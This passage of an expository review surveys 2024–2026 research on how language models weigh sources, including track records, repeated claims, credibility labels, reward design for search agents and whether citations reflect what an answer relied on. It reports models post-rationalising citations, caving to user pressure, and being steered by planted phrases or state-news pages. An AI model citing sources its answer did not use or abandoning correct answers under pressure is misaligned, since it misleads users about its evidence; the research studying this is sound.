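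A second experiment tested which words influenced Qwen's estimate. The researchers disrupted the model's processing of the analyst's description with random noise, then restored its original internal state one layer at a time and measured how much of the original estimate returned. The results were nearly identical for valid and impossible statistics. When most of the other sources agreed with the analyst, the description had almost no influence.

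Later training did little to fix the problem. Pradhan and Goley compared four stages of Olmo's training after pretraining. Between the first and last, the difference in the index between sensible and unsuitable methods rose from 0.44 to 0.61, but the difference between valid and impossible statistics rose only from 0.02 to 0.06. The researchers suggest that published statistics are nearly always consistent, so a model has little reason to learn to check them. If so, removing badly argued documents from a corpus could make the problem worse by leaving even fewer examples of bad numbers.

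### A checklist that names the flaws

Pradhan and Goley next added instructions to the prompt. A general instruction to evaluate the sources critically did not make the models more sceptical of impossible statistics. They also tried a checklist of the kinds of flaw they had planted, with an instruction to give less weight to any source that failed a check. One check, for example, was whether an interval's width fitted the sample size. They call this an "oracle" checklist because a developer could write it only by knowing the flaws in advance.

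The table gives the Source Preference Index when the analyst disagreed with everyone else.

| Model | Impossible statistics, no checklist | Valid statistics, no checklist | Impossible statistics, checklist | Valid statistics, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.50 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
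| Olmo 3.1 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.54 |

Pradhan and Goley consider the checklist a failure because, in models where it reduced trust in impossible statistics, it also reduced trust in valid ones. This is a real drawback. For example, Sonnet's index for an analyst with valid statistics fell from 0.72 to 0.42. In Qwen and Olmo, the checklist even increased trust in the impossible statistics.

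But the checklist did help the models tell valid statistics from impossible ones. For Opus, the index fell by 0.39 with impossible statistics and by 0.18 with valid ones. For GPT-5.4, it fell by 0.22 with impossible statistics and by 0.04 with valid ones. The gap between the two widened in all six models. Even with a list of what to look for, though, the models did not tell them apart dependably.

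### Swapping two track records

In those experiments, the models had little information about how often each source had been right before. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) supplied it directly. They wrote 500 fictional scenarios in which two observers disagree, for example about whether a binder is in the upper or lower cabinet. Earlier checks show that one observer was right in seven of eight past reports, and the other in four of eight.

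The researchers asked each model which observer had the better record and, in a separate request, which location the evidence supported. They then swapped the two records and changed nothing else. They measured the effect of the swap as the percentage of times the model chose the second observer's answer when that observer had the better record, minus the percentage when that observer had the worse one. A model that always follows the better record scores 100, and one whose choices never change scores 0.

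The table shows results for six of the 13 models on the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios. The last two columns come from related tests. One compared two messages that passed on the same original record with two based on separate records. The other changed only the order of the paragraphs, and a negative number in that test's column means the model favoured whatever came later.

| Model | Recognised the better record | Effect of swapping records | Effect of separate evidence | Effect of paragraph order |
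|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 20.0 | −8.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 58.7 | −43.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 75.0 | −13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 27.0 | −2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 35.0 | 5.7 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 42.3 | −0.2 |

Qwen3.8-27B almost always recognised the better observer, but the swap never changed its choice, whereas GPT-6 Sol changed its choice every time. Written reasoning may explain part of the difference, because the researchers ran the Qwen models without it and the commercial models at their providers' usual settings. It probably doesn't explain all of it, since the commercial models also differed widely from one another.

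Qwen3.8's recognition of the records was also less reliable than the 99.5% figure suggests. When both observers had the same record, it chose the option "equal" no more than 3% of the time, whereas GPT-6 Sol recognised equal records 99% of the time. Qwen3.8 may have learned to pick the larger of two numbers without assessing the sources.

Some models that ignored track records were good at recognising copied accounts. Adding a second messenger who passed on the same record changed Qwen3.5-27B's choices by only 5.7 points, while giving that messenger a separate record changed them by a further 58.7. These results fit the historians' rule that copied accounts don't count as extra witnesses. But paragraph order also strongly influenced the same model, even though order isn't evidence.

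### Why a low score can mislead

A model can use a piece of information and still get a low score for it, because the model has to choose one of two answers and a weaker consideration can't change a choice that a stronger one settles. Separate evidence had an effect of 42.3 points on GPT-6 Sol in the test above, but only 0.7 in another test. In that other test, the observers had either good records or records no better than chance, and this difference alone changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by 94.3 points, leaving little room for anything else to affect them.

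GPT-6 Sol may have been right to ignore independence there. Under the odds rule, sources that are right only half the time add nothing, however many there are. When the sources are good, a single report may be enough to choose between two answers.

The choices also have no single right answer. The binder's true location is unknown, and a model could reasonably consider when an observation was made or whether part of the binder's label was missing. So Zhang and colleagues measure how the choices change, not whether they are correct.

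Even so, never responding to a track record is hard to defend. Taken at face value, the eight earlier checks give the better observer a factor of 7 and the other a factor of 1. If both answers start out equally likely, the better observer's answer is seven times as likely to be right as the other's. Ignoring this makes sense only if something else in the scenario strongly favours the other answer.

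When the scenario included a trusted record of where the binder was, Qwen3.8 and GPT-6 Sol both answered correctly every time. Ordinary tests with clear answers could miss the differences they showed without it.

### Telling a model how to weigh evidence

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether extra text in the prompt could make three Qwen models use track records. The table gives the effect of swapping the two records, in percentage points, across all 500 scenarios.

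| Text added before the question | Qwen3.5-9B | Qwen3.5-27B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| Irrelevant text of similar length | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The relevant facts again, in prose | 0.2 | 25.6 | 13.6 |
| The same facts, organised by source | 0.2 | 25.2 | 17.8 |
| The organised facts and a weighing principle | 0.6 | 64.4 | 65.0 |

The principle was an instruction to consider each source's record, the quality of the current evidence, whether reports were independent and when the events happened. It also included warnings against counting copies as confirmation or relying on the order of the text alone, but did not specify which answer to choose. Adding it to the organised facts raised the effect of track records by 39.2 points in Qwen3.5-27B and by 47.2 in Qwen3.6-27B.

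Repeating the facts helped both models even without the principle. Organising the facts by source had no clear further effect on how much the models used track records. Repeating the facts and telling the models to use them therefore seem to have helped more than changing the layout.

With the principle, the smallest model still ignored track records, but the effect of separate evidence on its choices rose from 36.2 to 58.2 points. In Qwen3.5-27B, the principle also had the side effect of reducing the influence of the time of an event from 82.3 to 70.5 points. An instruction can thus make a model rely more on one kind of evidence and less on another.

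The principle may have worked better than the SMeL Test's warning because it came with the relevant facts, including the track records. The checklist of statistical flaws required the model to do a calculation first. But the experiments used different models and measured different things, so this comparison is only suggestive. Zhang and colleagues tested the principle on one family of models. Their scenarios have no right answers, so they could not show that the principle made the models' judgments more accurate.

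### Failing to ask where a document came from

In historians' terms, most of these are failures of internal criticism. Somebody had already done much of the external criticism for the model by giving it the document's web address or the observer's record. The model usually understood that information but didn't apply it when deciding what to believe. The impossible statistics also required internal criticism, because the model had to compare the analyst's numbers with the analyst's own description of the study.

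Trzoss, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Historical Time?* that models also failed at external criticism. They gave eight models the 2023 to 2025 history papers from the Matura, Poland's school-leaving exam. The models did extremely well overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average, 96.6%, while human candidates averaged 44.1%.

But six of the eight models failed a question from the 2024 paper on every attempt. It asked for a chronological order, which they tried to work out by comparing what the sources said instead of considering the context in which each was written. Only GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided this mistake. Trzoss and colleagues call it "source decontextualization", which means using a source as information about the world without treating it as a document that someone wrote at a particular time.

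A question from 2025 asked which of three documents came first. The eight models recognised the documents' names, but four scored nothing in three attempts, and GPT-5.4 scored only once. Wineburg's students read historical documents similarly, usually starting the text without first checking who wrote it.

Historians also use the contents of documents, for example to date them by the events they mention, but the models relied on content when the question called for something else. These are only a few questions from three examination papers, and the researchers gave the models no special instructions about how to treat sources. However, the high overall scores could easily hide this weakness, because a model can score well on historical knowledge without considering when a document was written.

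## Can models be trained to weigh sources better?

Training can make a model rely more on sources labelled as reliable and less on claims that merely appear twice. Teaching a model to change its answer only when the evidence justifies it is harder, because training it to resist false claims can also make it resist corrections.

### Repetition can beat a better source

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested which sources models favour when two documents conflict. The researchers made 7,440 pairs of descriptions of 373 fictional people, places, organisations and other entities. The descriptions in each pair differed in one detail, such as a date of birth, and both versions were equally plausible. The sources were also invented, and included government agencies, newspapers, social media accounts and named individuals. Thirteen open models, with 3 billion to 72 billion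 parameters, had to choose between the two versions.

For each pair, the researchers measured how much the answer changed when they added the sources:

preference = *P*(A | sources shown) − *P*(A | no sources shown)

Here *P*(A) is the probability the model gives to version A. Suppose it is 50% without sources, and 70% when version A comes from a government agency and version B from a social media account. The model's preference for the agency is then 20 percentage points. The researchers averaged this preference over all the pairs. They showed each pair in both orders because models often favour an option because of its position.

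Every model preferred a claim with a named source to one without. Overall, the models ranked government first, then newspapers, then individuals and social media accounts, and 11 of the 13 preferred both government and newspapers to either individuals or social media accounts. All 13 favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Most models seldom chose "Can't be answered" when they had that option, although nothing in the descriptions showed which version was right.

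But repeating the weaker source's claim reversed the ranking. In the next test, a government agency contradicted a social media claim that appeared in one of three ways.

| How the social media claim appeared | Average change in preference, in points |
|---|---|
| Two documents, from two different accounts | 33.9 |
| Two documents, both from the same account | 30.0 |
| One document, naming two accounts | 6.2 |

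All 13 models switched to the social media claim when they saw it in two documents, even when both came from the same account. When a single document named two accounts, they stayed with the government's claim. The models were therefore responding mostly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of witnesses, the mistake Langlois and Seignobos warned about in discussing copied manuscripts. Telling the models that repetition shouldn't influence their choice helped, but usually not enough.

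Schuster and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models, to ignore repetition:

1. A frozen copy of the model reads two conflicting documents once each, and its answer becomes the target.
2. The model being trained reads the same documents with one of them repeated, and the software penalises it for departing from the target.
3. A smaller penalty, a fifth of the total, keeps the model's answers the same when nothing is repeated.

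The model was trained with newspapers and individuals as sources, then tested on government agencies and social media accounts, with a prompt telling it to consider credibility. When an unattributed claim competed with a government one, repetition changed the model's preference by 45.9 points before training and 9.55 points after, a reduction of 79.2%. The trained model kept 72.5% of its original preference for the government source. When a social media claim competed with a government one, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2.

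Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that removing duplicate documents would have solved the problem in this experiment. Duplicates are harder to remove from web data, where copies are seldom identical. The training examples also never contained two separate sources that agreed, so the model had no opportunity to learn that a second independent source should count for more than a repeated document.

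### Is the ranking a skill or a prejudice?

The frozen copy's preferences set the target, so this training preserves the model's existing ranking of sources, which is useful only if that ranking is good. When a reader knows nothing else, the type of source is a reasonable first guide to its reliability. For example, a civil registry is more likely than a stranger on social media to have someone's date of birth right.

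The same ranking can be dangerous when a government has something to hide. *Generating Media Background Checks for Automated Source Critical Reasoning* (Schlichtkrull, 2024) reports that a popular chatbot denied war crimes after retrieving an article from Syrian state news. Schuster and colleagues say that no ranking is perfect for every context. They mention an old study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda* on the subject of atomic submarines. The preference for popular sources is also doubtful, since the Google team that scored websites for accuracy found little relationship between a site's accuracy and its popularity.

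The experiment cannot show whether the models' ranking of sources reflects skill or prejudice, because the sources had no track records and neither version was correct. A skilled reader would start from the type of source but adjust their estimate of its reliability for the subject, a known motive or a long record of mistakes, while a prejudiced reader would keep the same ranking regardless.

In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) had models judge whether several pieces of evidence supported a claim, refuted it or were insufficient. Each source had a label rating its trustworthiness. When the researchers swapped "high" and "low" without changing the evidence, 10.5% of Qwen3-8B's confident verdicts changed, which is hard to call skill at weighing sources.

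Su and colleagues think labels should affect only a model's confidence and whether it asks for more evidence, not its verdict. That seems too strict, because when two sources disagree, their reliability is a good reason to prefer one answer. Dropping a verdict is also reasonable when all the sources turn out to be weak. But some verdicts flipped between "supports" and "refutes". In a smaller model the researchers had fine-tuned, 74% of these reversals occurred when every trusted source lost its rating at once, which is a reason to doubt the original verdict but not to believe the opposite.

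### Training a model to use labels

Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, developed a method called credibility-aware generation, which trains a model to use a label on each retrieved document. To make the training examples, they do the following:

1. A search program scores how well each document, or each sentence, matches a question. It labels the text as high, medium or low credibility.
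2. GPT-3.5 receives the question, the labelled text and the correct answer, and writes an explanation that refers to both the content and the labels.
3. The model trains on these examples, learning to produce the explanation from the question and the labelled text.

In training, "credibility" therefore meant only relevance. When testing the model, the researchers used a broader definition:

credibility = min(max(*R* − ⌊*T*/*t*⌋, 1), *S*)

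*R* is the document's relevance and *S* is its source's reliability, both rated from 1 to 3. *T* is the document's age, and *t* is how long news on that question stays current, so an article loses one level each time that period passes. The formula then takes the lower of the two results, so a perfectly relevant new article from a source rated 1 still gets a 1.

One test had 480 multiple-choice questions about the news, with three machine-written fake articles for every real one. Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, answered 20.4% correctly without labels and 31.5% with labels in its prompt. A Mistral model trained with Pan and colleagues' method answered 61.3% correctly. Random guessing would have scored 25%. The training taught the model to use labels, and this skill carried over from relevance to reliability. But the labels made the test easier than judging real news, because every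 fake article had a low rating.

Pan and colleagues also compared their method with deleting low-credibility documents before the model reads them. Their trained version of Llama 2 7B, which read every document, scored 44.2% on the news questions. Most of the other models scored below 30% with deletion, but they had not had the same training. The closest comparison is a Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on similar questions without the labels or explanations, which scored 40.8% with deletion. The gap between these two models was wider on the other six tests, at 11 to 22 points. Keeping doubtful documents seems to help, but some of the advantage may come from training on explanations.

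The quality of the labels matters a great deal. When the researchers gave "high" labels only to passages that supported the correct answer, the trained Llama model's average score on three tests rose by 14.4 points. Because the model has learned to follow somebody else's judgement, a wrong or forged label would probably mislead it more than it would mislead an untrained model.

### Background checks on news outlets

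A written description of a source can explain why it is unreliable and on what subjects. Schlichtkrull collected 6,709 such descriptions from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website where volunteers document news outlets' owners, funding, political leanings and failed fact-checks. A description of Natural News, for example, might mention that the site promotes alternative medicine and makes money by selling health supplements, which gives readers a reason to doubt its medical advice in particular.

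The website doesn't cover every outlet, so Schlichtkrull had language models write new checks. Software ran seven standard searches on an outlet and extracted answers from the results, which the model added to its draft one at a time. This is an automated form of the fact-checkers' lateral reading.

The checks were far from complete. GPT-3.5 reproduced 22.7% of the facts in the human-written versions without searching and 26.1% with searching. The scoring was imperfect, since the human versions scored only 84.1% when compared with themselves. The most common omissions were names, such as the editor's.

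Even so, people found the checks useful. Eleven researchers in language technology each answered ten questions using two web pages that disagreed. On a scale from 1 (very easy) to 5 (very difficult), they rated deciding which page to trust at 2.88 without a background check and 1.95 with one. They also found the questions somewhat easier to answer, but that difference could have been due to chance.

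Schlichtkrull then had GPT-4 answer questions from a single web page, with and without a machine-written check on its source. In 220 comparisons, the same eleven people preferred the answer that used the check 165 times and the other answer 26 times. They also rated the answers that used checks as less misleading, at 1.57 out of 5 compared with 2.58. The study measured readers' opinions, not whether the checks made the answers more accurate.

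This method doesn't require training the model that answers, so it is easy to add to an existing system. But it depends on the pages the search finds, which may also be unreliable. Schlichtkrull describes the problem as "turtles all the way down", because every background check could need its own check.

### What reward can teach

In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A common version compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, there is nothing to reinforce. A model that never considers a source's record might therefore never learn to do so from rewards alone.

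Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, tested this with a puzzle about a locked chest. A key normally opens the chest 80% of the time. Occasionally the lock has changed, so the key never works and the player needs another tool, such as a hammer. If locks change with probability *ν*, then after *k* failures the probability that this one has changed is:

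*ν* / (*ν* + (1 − *ν*) · 0.2^*k*)

When *ν* is 5%, this is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. On a last attempt, the hammer is the better choice when this is above about 44%, so a good player switches after two failures.

The researchers trained small models from scratch on 9 million games by a player that switched with these probabilities. The models learned to do the same, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. Reinforcement learning changed these figures to 10% and 77%. It made the models better at choosing, but their choices no longer matched the true probabilities. This is a drawback for weighing sources, because a user may need to know that an answer is only 57% likely.

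The results changed when the training games rarely showed a player switching in time. When players switched in one of every 23 decisions after two failures, nine of ten runs with small groups learned to switch. When they switched in one of every 232 or less often, none of 90 runs learned to, and reinforcement learning made switching even rarer. But with four to eight times as much practice, 15 of 20 runs at the one-in-232 level succeeded. A run had an even chance of learning to switch once about 35 of its groups could be expected to include at least one attempt that switched and won.

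So reward can strengthen a rare use of evidence, but only if the model already tries it often enough. This may be a problem for models like Qwen3.8-27B, whose choices did not change when Zhang and colleagues swapped two observers' track records. The comparison is loose, because the puzzle models had at most 85 million weights and learned from their own failures, not from other people's reports. If it holds, developers should first show a model examples of good source criticism and then reward it for criticizing sources in the same way.

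What the model learns also depends on what happens to predict the reward. Su and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-8B for correct verdicts and for citing evidence, but not for using trust labels. However, every claim with a low-trust source in their training set was false. Swapping the labels changed 10.5% of the model's confident verdicts before training and 15.0% after. The increase came from verdicts changing to or from "insufficient evidence", while outright reversals fell from 4.2% to 2.6%.

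To weaken the shortcut, they trained models on each claim twice, swapping the labels but keeping the correct verdict the same. In a model with 4 billion weights, this reduced label-driven changes by 7% to 35% in four of six settings, but it did not reduce outright reversals. It had no detectable effect on the model with 8 billion weights.

### Rewarding search agents for better evidence

Developers often train search agents, models that look for information over several steps, by rewarding correct final answers. *SOAR* (2026) points out that the model gets the same reward whether it based its answer on evidence or already remembered it. Other methods reward the evidence too. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) requires the cited pages to support each step of the answer, and *STAMP* (2026) gives credit to the search step that first found a supporting page. But a page can fully support a false statement,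 as The Onion's satirical article about eating rocks did.

Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, designed a reward that comes closer to source criticism. A judge model makes up to six checks, in this order:

1. An important claim cites a relevant document.
2. At least two cited documents support the claim.
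3. Those documents have independent origins.
4. The answer does not overlook a disagreement between documents.
5. The answer attributes each side of a disagreement to its source, or, if the documents agree, does not overstate what they show.
6. The answer resolves any disagreement by considering the sources' authority, dates and consistency.

An answer's score is the number of the first check it fails, or 7 if it passes them all. The researchers scored 256 answers from Yuanbao, an assistant from the Chinese company Tencent. An automatic checker had accepted them all as correct, but in 33.2% the assistant cited several pages with the same origin, and in another 12.5% it overlooked a conflict.

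Ordinary answers contained too few examples of the later checks to train a good judge, so the researchers constructed more. A judge with 4 billion weights matched the correct score 54.7% of the time after imitating a larger model's judgements, 73.5% after reinforcement learning alone, and 83.9% after both. This fits the idea that a model needs examples of good behaviour before reward can strengthen it.

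Zhao and colleagues then used this judge to reward Qwen3-8B for its answers to questions using a fixed set of documents. On 512 test questions, the average score from a separate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rose from 2.83 to 4.19. Much of that improvement came from learning to cite sources at all, as the number of answers that failed the first check fell from 186 to 20. Among answers that passed the first two checks, the share with independent sources rose only from 57% to 65%. After training, fewer than 10% of answers passed every check.

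The model also did not learn to find better sources, because it could not search and each document came with an authority rating. The reward measures how well an answer uses its documents, not whether the answer is true.

Rewarding a model simply for admitting that sources conflict would have a different weakness. In *ConflictScore*, Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) propose a measure that includes the share of relevant documents that contradict each claim. Lower scores are better. If nine pages repeat a myth and one corrects it, stating the myth scores 0.1 and stating the correction scores 0.9. An answer that reports both views scores best, but the measure doesn't reward the model for saying which view is better supported.

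### Compliance and stubbornness

A developer might try to teach a model to use evidence well by rewarding it whenever its answer agrees with the supplied passage. If the passages in training are always right, the model can get the full reward by copying them, and it won't learn to recognize when a passage might be wrong. Huang (2026), in *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a passage with a wrong date. A method that makes the model rely more on that passage will make its answer more faithful to the passage but less accurate.

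*Beyond Belief* (2026) found a similar problem in models that can take actions, such as sending a payment. Training a model only on genuine requests made it more likely to act. More capable models aren't necessarily better at avoiding this kind of problem. *When Context Misleads* (2026) compared Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. The largest was much better than the smallest at learning from examples in its prompt (72.3% compared with 44.9%), but slightly worse at resisting misleading ones (24.1% compared with 27.6%).

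A model trained only on misleading passages can succeed by ignoring everything it reads. In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) therefore show the model each question in four versions: with no added text, with a misleading hint, with a correct hint and with irrelevant text. They choose questions that the model answers correctly alone but wrongly after a misleading hint, and train it to prefer the correct answer equally in all four versions.

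Before training, misleading hints turned 35.0% of Qwen3-4B's correct answers into wrong ones. After training, they turned 16.3%, and accuracy didn't fall in the other three versions. A Llama model trained only on misleading hints became much worse at answering when the hint was correct.

This is a better design, but it still doesn't require the model to learn anything from a document. The model could already answer the training questions, and the preferred answer was the same in every version, so it could always have succeeded by ignoring the added text. To show that a model can use evidence, a test needs questions the model gets wrong at first.

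Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, test both whether a model keeps its right answers under pressure and whether it corrects its wrong ones when given evidence. When the model's first answer is right, the user suggests a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure. When the first answer is wrong, the model receives a note with evidence for the right one. Llama 3.1 8B gave up 70.5% of its correct answers under pressure and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones after seeing the evidence. It corrected only 53.9% when the user presented the same note as a personal opinion.

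The researchers trained models to resist pressure, use evidence, or do both. On one set of fact-checking questions, teaching Llama 3.1 to resist pressure reduced unjustified changes by 32.9 points but also reduced justified corrections by 53.7. Training on both goals worked much better on those questions, reducing unjustified changes by 26.4 points and slightly increasing justified corrections. But it failed to improve both abilities in seven of 16 combinations of model and question set. One reason may be that the two behaviours depend on many of the same parts of the network.

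### Testing whether a change of mind is justified

Ma and colleagues' notes were all meant to support the right answer, so a model could do well by believing every note. A more complete test would also vary the quality of the evidence, and use invented facts so that the right response is known. Suppose a model has good reason to think there is an 80% chance that a binder is in the upper cabinet and a 20% chance that it is in the lower one. The odds rule gives the probability the model should assign to the lower cabinet after each kind of new information, if it takes the observers' records at face value.

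| New information pointing to the lower cabinet | Justified probability |
|---|---|
| A report from an observer who was right in seven of eight earlier checks | 64% |
| The same report, shown twice | 64% |
| Independent reports from two observers with that record | 92% |
| A report from an observer who was right in four of eight | 20% |
| A user who insists but gives no evidence | 20% |
| A passage about something else | 20% |

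The score would be the distance between the model's probability and the justified one. Developers would have to report it separately for the cases that call for a change and those that don't, because a model that never changed its probability would get half of these rows exactly right. They should also use the same questions in every row. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) found that when passages with enough information came from one collection of questions and passages without it came from another, models learned to answer or abstain based on the collection.

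Swapping the sources' names would help show whether a model is judging sources by their records or favoring certain types of source. If a government agency and a private individual have equally long and accurate records on the same subject, swapping their names should make little difference. With only eight earlier checks, the type of source could still reasonably matter, but it should matter less as the record grows.

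Models can pass at least part of such a test. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026), a model estimated a patient's risk of needing a ventilator. Weak, moderate and strong signs of improvement lowered its estimate by 11.7, 18.7 and 25.6 percentage points on average, while neutral or repeated information had little effect. But all of this evidence was about the patient, and the model did not have to judge who was reporting it. On the web, a model would also have to find out each source's track record for itself.

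## Do a model's citations show what its answer relied on?

A claim often comes from the page cited after it, but a model can also answer from memory and then cite a page that seems to match. In 2026 experiments on small and medium-sized open models, the reported rate of this kind of behaviour ranged from about 1% to 20%, depending on the model, the questions and the test. In an earlier experiment on a larger model, it was as high as 57%.

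### Correct citations and faithful ones

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes correct citations from faithful ones. A citation is correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful if the document also helped cause the model to make it.

Suppose a user asks for the capital of Germany, and the search system finds one document saying that the capital is Berlin and another saying that Berlin has the best nightlife. A model that takes its answer from the first document and cites it has given a faithful citation. But most models can answer this from memory. A model that does so and then looks for a supporting document will probably cite the same one, and the user will see the same text. This citation is correct but unfaithful, and Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. If the model cites the nightlife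 document just because it contains the word "Berlin", the citation is incorrect as well.

Most tests of citations measure only correctness, usually by asking a second model whether the cited page supports the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes scores of this kind, ranging from 78% to 94%, for commercial research tools. To find out whether an answer relied on the page it cites, researchers have to change something and see how the model responds.

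### Moving a citation with a few words

Wallat and colleagues tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that the company Cohere trained to give cited answers. They used real questions that people had asked, with five Wikipedia passages for each. The test has three steps:

1. The model answers a question and cites passages.
2. The researchers copy a short phrase that the model had given a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", and add it to the end of a different passage.
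3. The model answers again, and the researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage.

A few words planted in a passage without context don't support a claim, so a model that cites passages for their content shouldn't cite the altered passage. Command R+ cited it 12% of the time when the researchers had picked the passage at random, 55% when the model had already cited the passage for something else, and 57% when it had identified the passage as relevant but not cited it. Wallat and colleagues describe this as post-rationalisation in up to 57% of citations. But the figure measures how often the model cited a passage containing a planted phrase, not the share of its ordinary citations that are unfaithful.

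In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion weights. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added four words from its answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although it still had the passage about Ledger.

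As a control, Khan and Bhuyan also worked out how often the model would cite each passage without the planted phrase, and subtracted that from the rate with it. For a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, the control rate is essentially zero, because removing the phrase restores the original prompt and this model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. For a passage from an unrelated question, they measured a control rate of 0.2%.

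The control made the biggest difference for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. Without planting, the model cited all of these passages, because the researchers had selected them on that basis. After planting, it cited 79% to 90% of them somewhere in the new answer, so this high rate isn't evidence that planting caused the citations. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the right sentence, the planted phrase raised the rate by 11 to 20 percentage points.

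The table shows how often the citation moved to a retrieved passage that the model had not cited before. The last three columns cover models that developers had trained further to search for answers.

| Questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| HAGRID (Wikipedia) | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
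| QAMPARI (Wikipedia) | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| RAGTruth (other web text) | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

Khan and Bhuyan summarise the rate for Qwen on Wikipedia-based questions as about one citation in seven. That fits two of the three question sets, but the rate on QAMPARI was about one in eleven. They don't know why the rate was so much lower for other web text.

They also acknowledge that a model citing the altered passage could simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the planted words really are there. The test also doesn't prove that the original citation was unfaithful. The model may have taken Ledger's name from the right passage and still chosen its citation by matching words.

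### Why 57% became 14%

Both studies used Natural Questions, but one found a rate of 57% and the other 14% for retrieved passages that the model had not cited. The control is zero for these passages, so it explains none of the gap.

Part of the difference comes from how the studies counted. Wallat and colleagues counted only the cases in which the original phrase reappeared in the new answer (63% to 70% of the total), while Khan and Bhuyan counted every case. By Khan and Bhuyan's method, Wallat and colleagues' 57% would fall to between 36% and 40%.

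The rest of the disagreement probably comes from the models and their instructions. Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence, so their model could cite the altered passage only by dropping the original one. Command R+ can cite several passages for the same phrase, so it could add the altered passage and keep the original. It also decides which passages are relevant before it writes, and may readily cite any passage it has already selected. Neither study tested these explanations. However, the two studies found similar rates for passages picked at random, 12% and 10.8%, so their results differ mainly for passages that were already related to the question.

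### Rewarding correct answers

Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search are versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that their developers trained further with reinforcement learning, mainly rewarding correct final answers. Khan and Bhuyan found no sign that this training made citations more faithful. The only statistically significant difference was that R-Search did 3.0 points worse than the original model on RAGTruth.

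The study would probably have detected an improvement of about seven points, but it could have missed a smaller one. The researchers also gave every model the same five passages and let none of them search, so the result may not apply to the agents in normal use. Still, we should expect this result from rewards that ignore citations. Even the more demanding reward that Zhao and colleagues designed doesn't check whether the model relied on the documents it cites.

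Khan and Bhuyan propose using their test during training. Software would plant a phrase in an uncited passage and penalise the model if its citation moved to that passage. They have not tried this. In their test, they always planted the phrase at the end of a passage, so a model trained the same way might only learn to ignore the last few words.

### Changing the facts in the passages

Another way to tell whether a model is answering from memory is to change the facts it reads. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) took a number or date that appeared in both the answer and the retrieved passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. A model that reports the false value got it from the passages, and one that repeats the original value probably got it from memory. For example, after they changed the date of the film *Smokey and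 the Bandit* from 1977 to 1952, the model still wrote 1977 and cited three passages, none of which now gave that date.

The rate of answers from memory rose from 1.2% in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion weights to 13.3% in one with 14 billion, and was highest, at 15.7%, in a Llama model with 8 billion. In the four largest models, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory had a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages. Readers could therefore infer almost nothing about where an answer came from by seeing that it had a citation.

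These rates depend on how the researchers changed the facts. The rate for the largest Qwen model was 8.5% when they moved dates by two to five years and 17.6% when they moved them by more than a century. Refusing to believe an absurd date is good judgement, so the lower figure is probably the better estimate. In an earlier version, the researchers forgot to change the passages' titles, so a model could still read "2016" in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics". That mistake roughly doubled the measured rates.

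In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model reported the false value but also gave the value it had learned in training and warned that the source seemed wrong. This is more useful than copying or ignoring the passage without comment, and much closer to what a historian would do.

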